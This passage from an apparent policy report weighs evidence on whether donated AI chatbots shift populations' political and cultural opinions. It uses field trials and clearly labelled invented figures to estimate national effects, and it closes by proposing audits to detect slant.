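There is much less evidence from the countries that receive most donated systems. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, offered 832 recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-based chatbot on WhatsApp. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility* covers messages from November 2025 to April 2026, about one per person per week. People asked about their grants and businesses, but also about family conflicts, sick children and market prices.

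Advice on a family conflict can convey values on matters that never come up in an argument about basic income, such as whether a wife should defer to her husband's parents. GiveDirectly recorded what people asked but did not test whether the answers changed their views. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of research on people's interactions with AI, notes that usage logs show realistic behaviour but are not designed to establish cause.

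A trial in Benin was designed to test whether using a chatbot changes people's political views. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election of 12 April 2026 and assign them at random to three groups. One gets no help, one gets a free general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and one gets the same chatbot and a fact-checking service. The researchers will compare the students' political knowledge, opinions, trust in institutions and votes. The chatbots were to be available for about six weeks, and the project runs until June 2027, so there are no results yet. University students are also far from typical in a country where only 32 per cent of people have internet access.

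*Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2024) registers a larger trial in Latin America. The plan is to give 12,000 people different AI tools and news reports and track their opinions for several weeks, ending in December 2026. If the tools come from suppliers in different countries, this could be the first good test of whether the choice of supplier matters. *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (University of Virginia, 2026) describes an experiment for Brazil's October elections in which an AI talks on WhatsApp with people who distrust electoral institutions. Like the British experiments, it tests deliberate persuasion.

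None of these trials is designed to follow people through years of using a donated system. A null result from Benin would therefore be weak evidence against the claim that AI tutors in schools gradually change a generation's values.

### An estimate for a whole country

The step from an experiment to a nation takes some arithmetic. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 per cent of adults use a donated model, 10 per cent of those users discuss a particular issue with it, the discussion moves their opinions by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the change lasts. The national average then moves by:

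0.30 × 0.10 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.045 points

Only three adults in a hundred ever discuss the issue, so even strong persuasion hardly affects the average. If those adults shifted by Hackenburg and colleagues' 8.34 points instead of 3, and 40 per cent of the change lasted, the average across all adults would still shift by only 0.1 points.

The share of people reached makes more difference. The UK AI Security Institute found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. Using that share instead of 3 per cent, with the other invented figures unchanged, gives about 0.2 points. This estimate is generous, since those voters were not all asking about the same issue.

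The next table varies who uses the model and how many of them encounter the issue. It keeps the 3-point change, half of which lasts. All its figures are invented too.

| Invented case | Share using the model (per cent) | Share of users who encounter the issue (per cent) | Average change in the group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a free chatbot | 30 | 10 | 0.045 |
| The same adults after a year of daily use | 30 | 50 | 0.225 |
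| Adults who claim benefits through a government assistant | 60 | 5 | 0.045 |
| Pupils with a civics tutor | 90 | 80 | 1.08 |

Daily use makes it more likely that an issue will come up eventually. A government service can reach more people but covers a narrower range of topics, and here the two effects cancel out unless the service raises the issue itself. For example, if a health assistant used by 60 per cent of adults advised all of them on who should hear a diagnosis first, the average would move by 0.9 points.

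Schools reach many people and teach a fixed syllabus. Schoolwork is already the most common use of one popular free chatbot in most countries, especially poor ones. If pupils are a fifth of the population, the civics tutor moves the national average by only about 0.2 points, but new pupils enter school every year. Pupils' opinions may be less settled than adults', so the tutor could change them more at first, with a smaller share of the change lasting.

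The calculation leaves out people who never use the model. According to research described by MIT Sloan, teachers who plan lessons with AI and journalists who edit with it may pass its cultural leanings on to pupils and readers. A few thousand teachers could reach more people than an app with a million downloads.

### Whether small changes add up

No opinion poll would detect a change of 0.045 points, but it could still matter if it kept happening in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* argues that small but systematic stereotyping can have real consequences when models repeat it in billions of conversations. Researchers at USC Dornsife think AI is already shaping what people consider polite, clear or a good answer.

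Whether such changes accumulate depends mostly on how fast they fade. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model moves a country's average opinion by 0.1 points every month. If nothing fades, the total reaches 6 points in five years. If 40 per cent of the accumulated change survives each month, roughly the share Hackenburg and colleagues found remaining after one month, the total never exceeds 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17 points. If 95 per cent survives, the limit is 2 points.

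Hackenburg and colleagues checked only once, so they could not tell whether the remaining 40 per cent would also fade or would last. If it lasted, repeated persuasion could add up to a large change. Velez and colleagues asked one of their questions every week and saw no clear growth in the effect, but the study lasted only eight weeks and participants' exposure was tiny. Nobody has yet measured how quickly a change fades after a year of daily use, which would do more to settle the argument than another experiment on how persuasive models can be.

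The main counterargument is that people choose their sources and resist the ones they distrust. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check facts. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8 per cent of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64.2 per cent of conservatives. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) used chatbots to argue for higher or lower defence spending. Some conservatives whose chatbot argued for cuts changed the subject to immigration or distrust of government.

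Suspicion also makes people harder to persuade. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model persuades less well when people think it is politically biased, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before the conversation helps people resist. A chatbot known to come from a rival power might therefore persuade poorly. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes research that found traditional campaign methods currently work better than chatbots at scale, and AIhub notes that chatbots can persuade only people who are willing to talk to them.

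This reply is weaker for gifts than for the general market, because a ministry picks the donated assistant and the nurse or pupil who uses it usually cannot choose another. Warnings also did not help much against slanted writing suggestions, which few people recognised as persuasion. Someone other than the user therefore has to look for the bias. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion must show up in a model's answers, so auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and watch for changes. A ministry could do this with a donated AI tutor before each school year and compare the answers with those of its old model.
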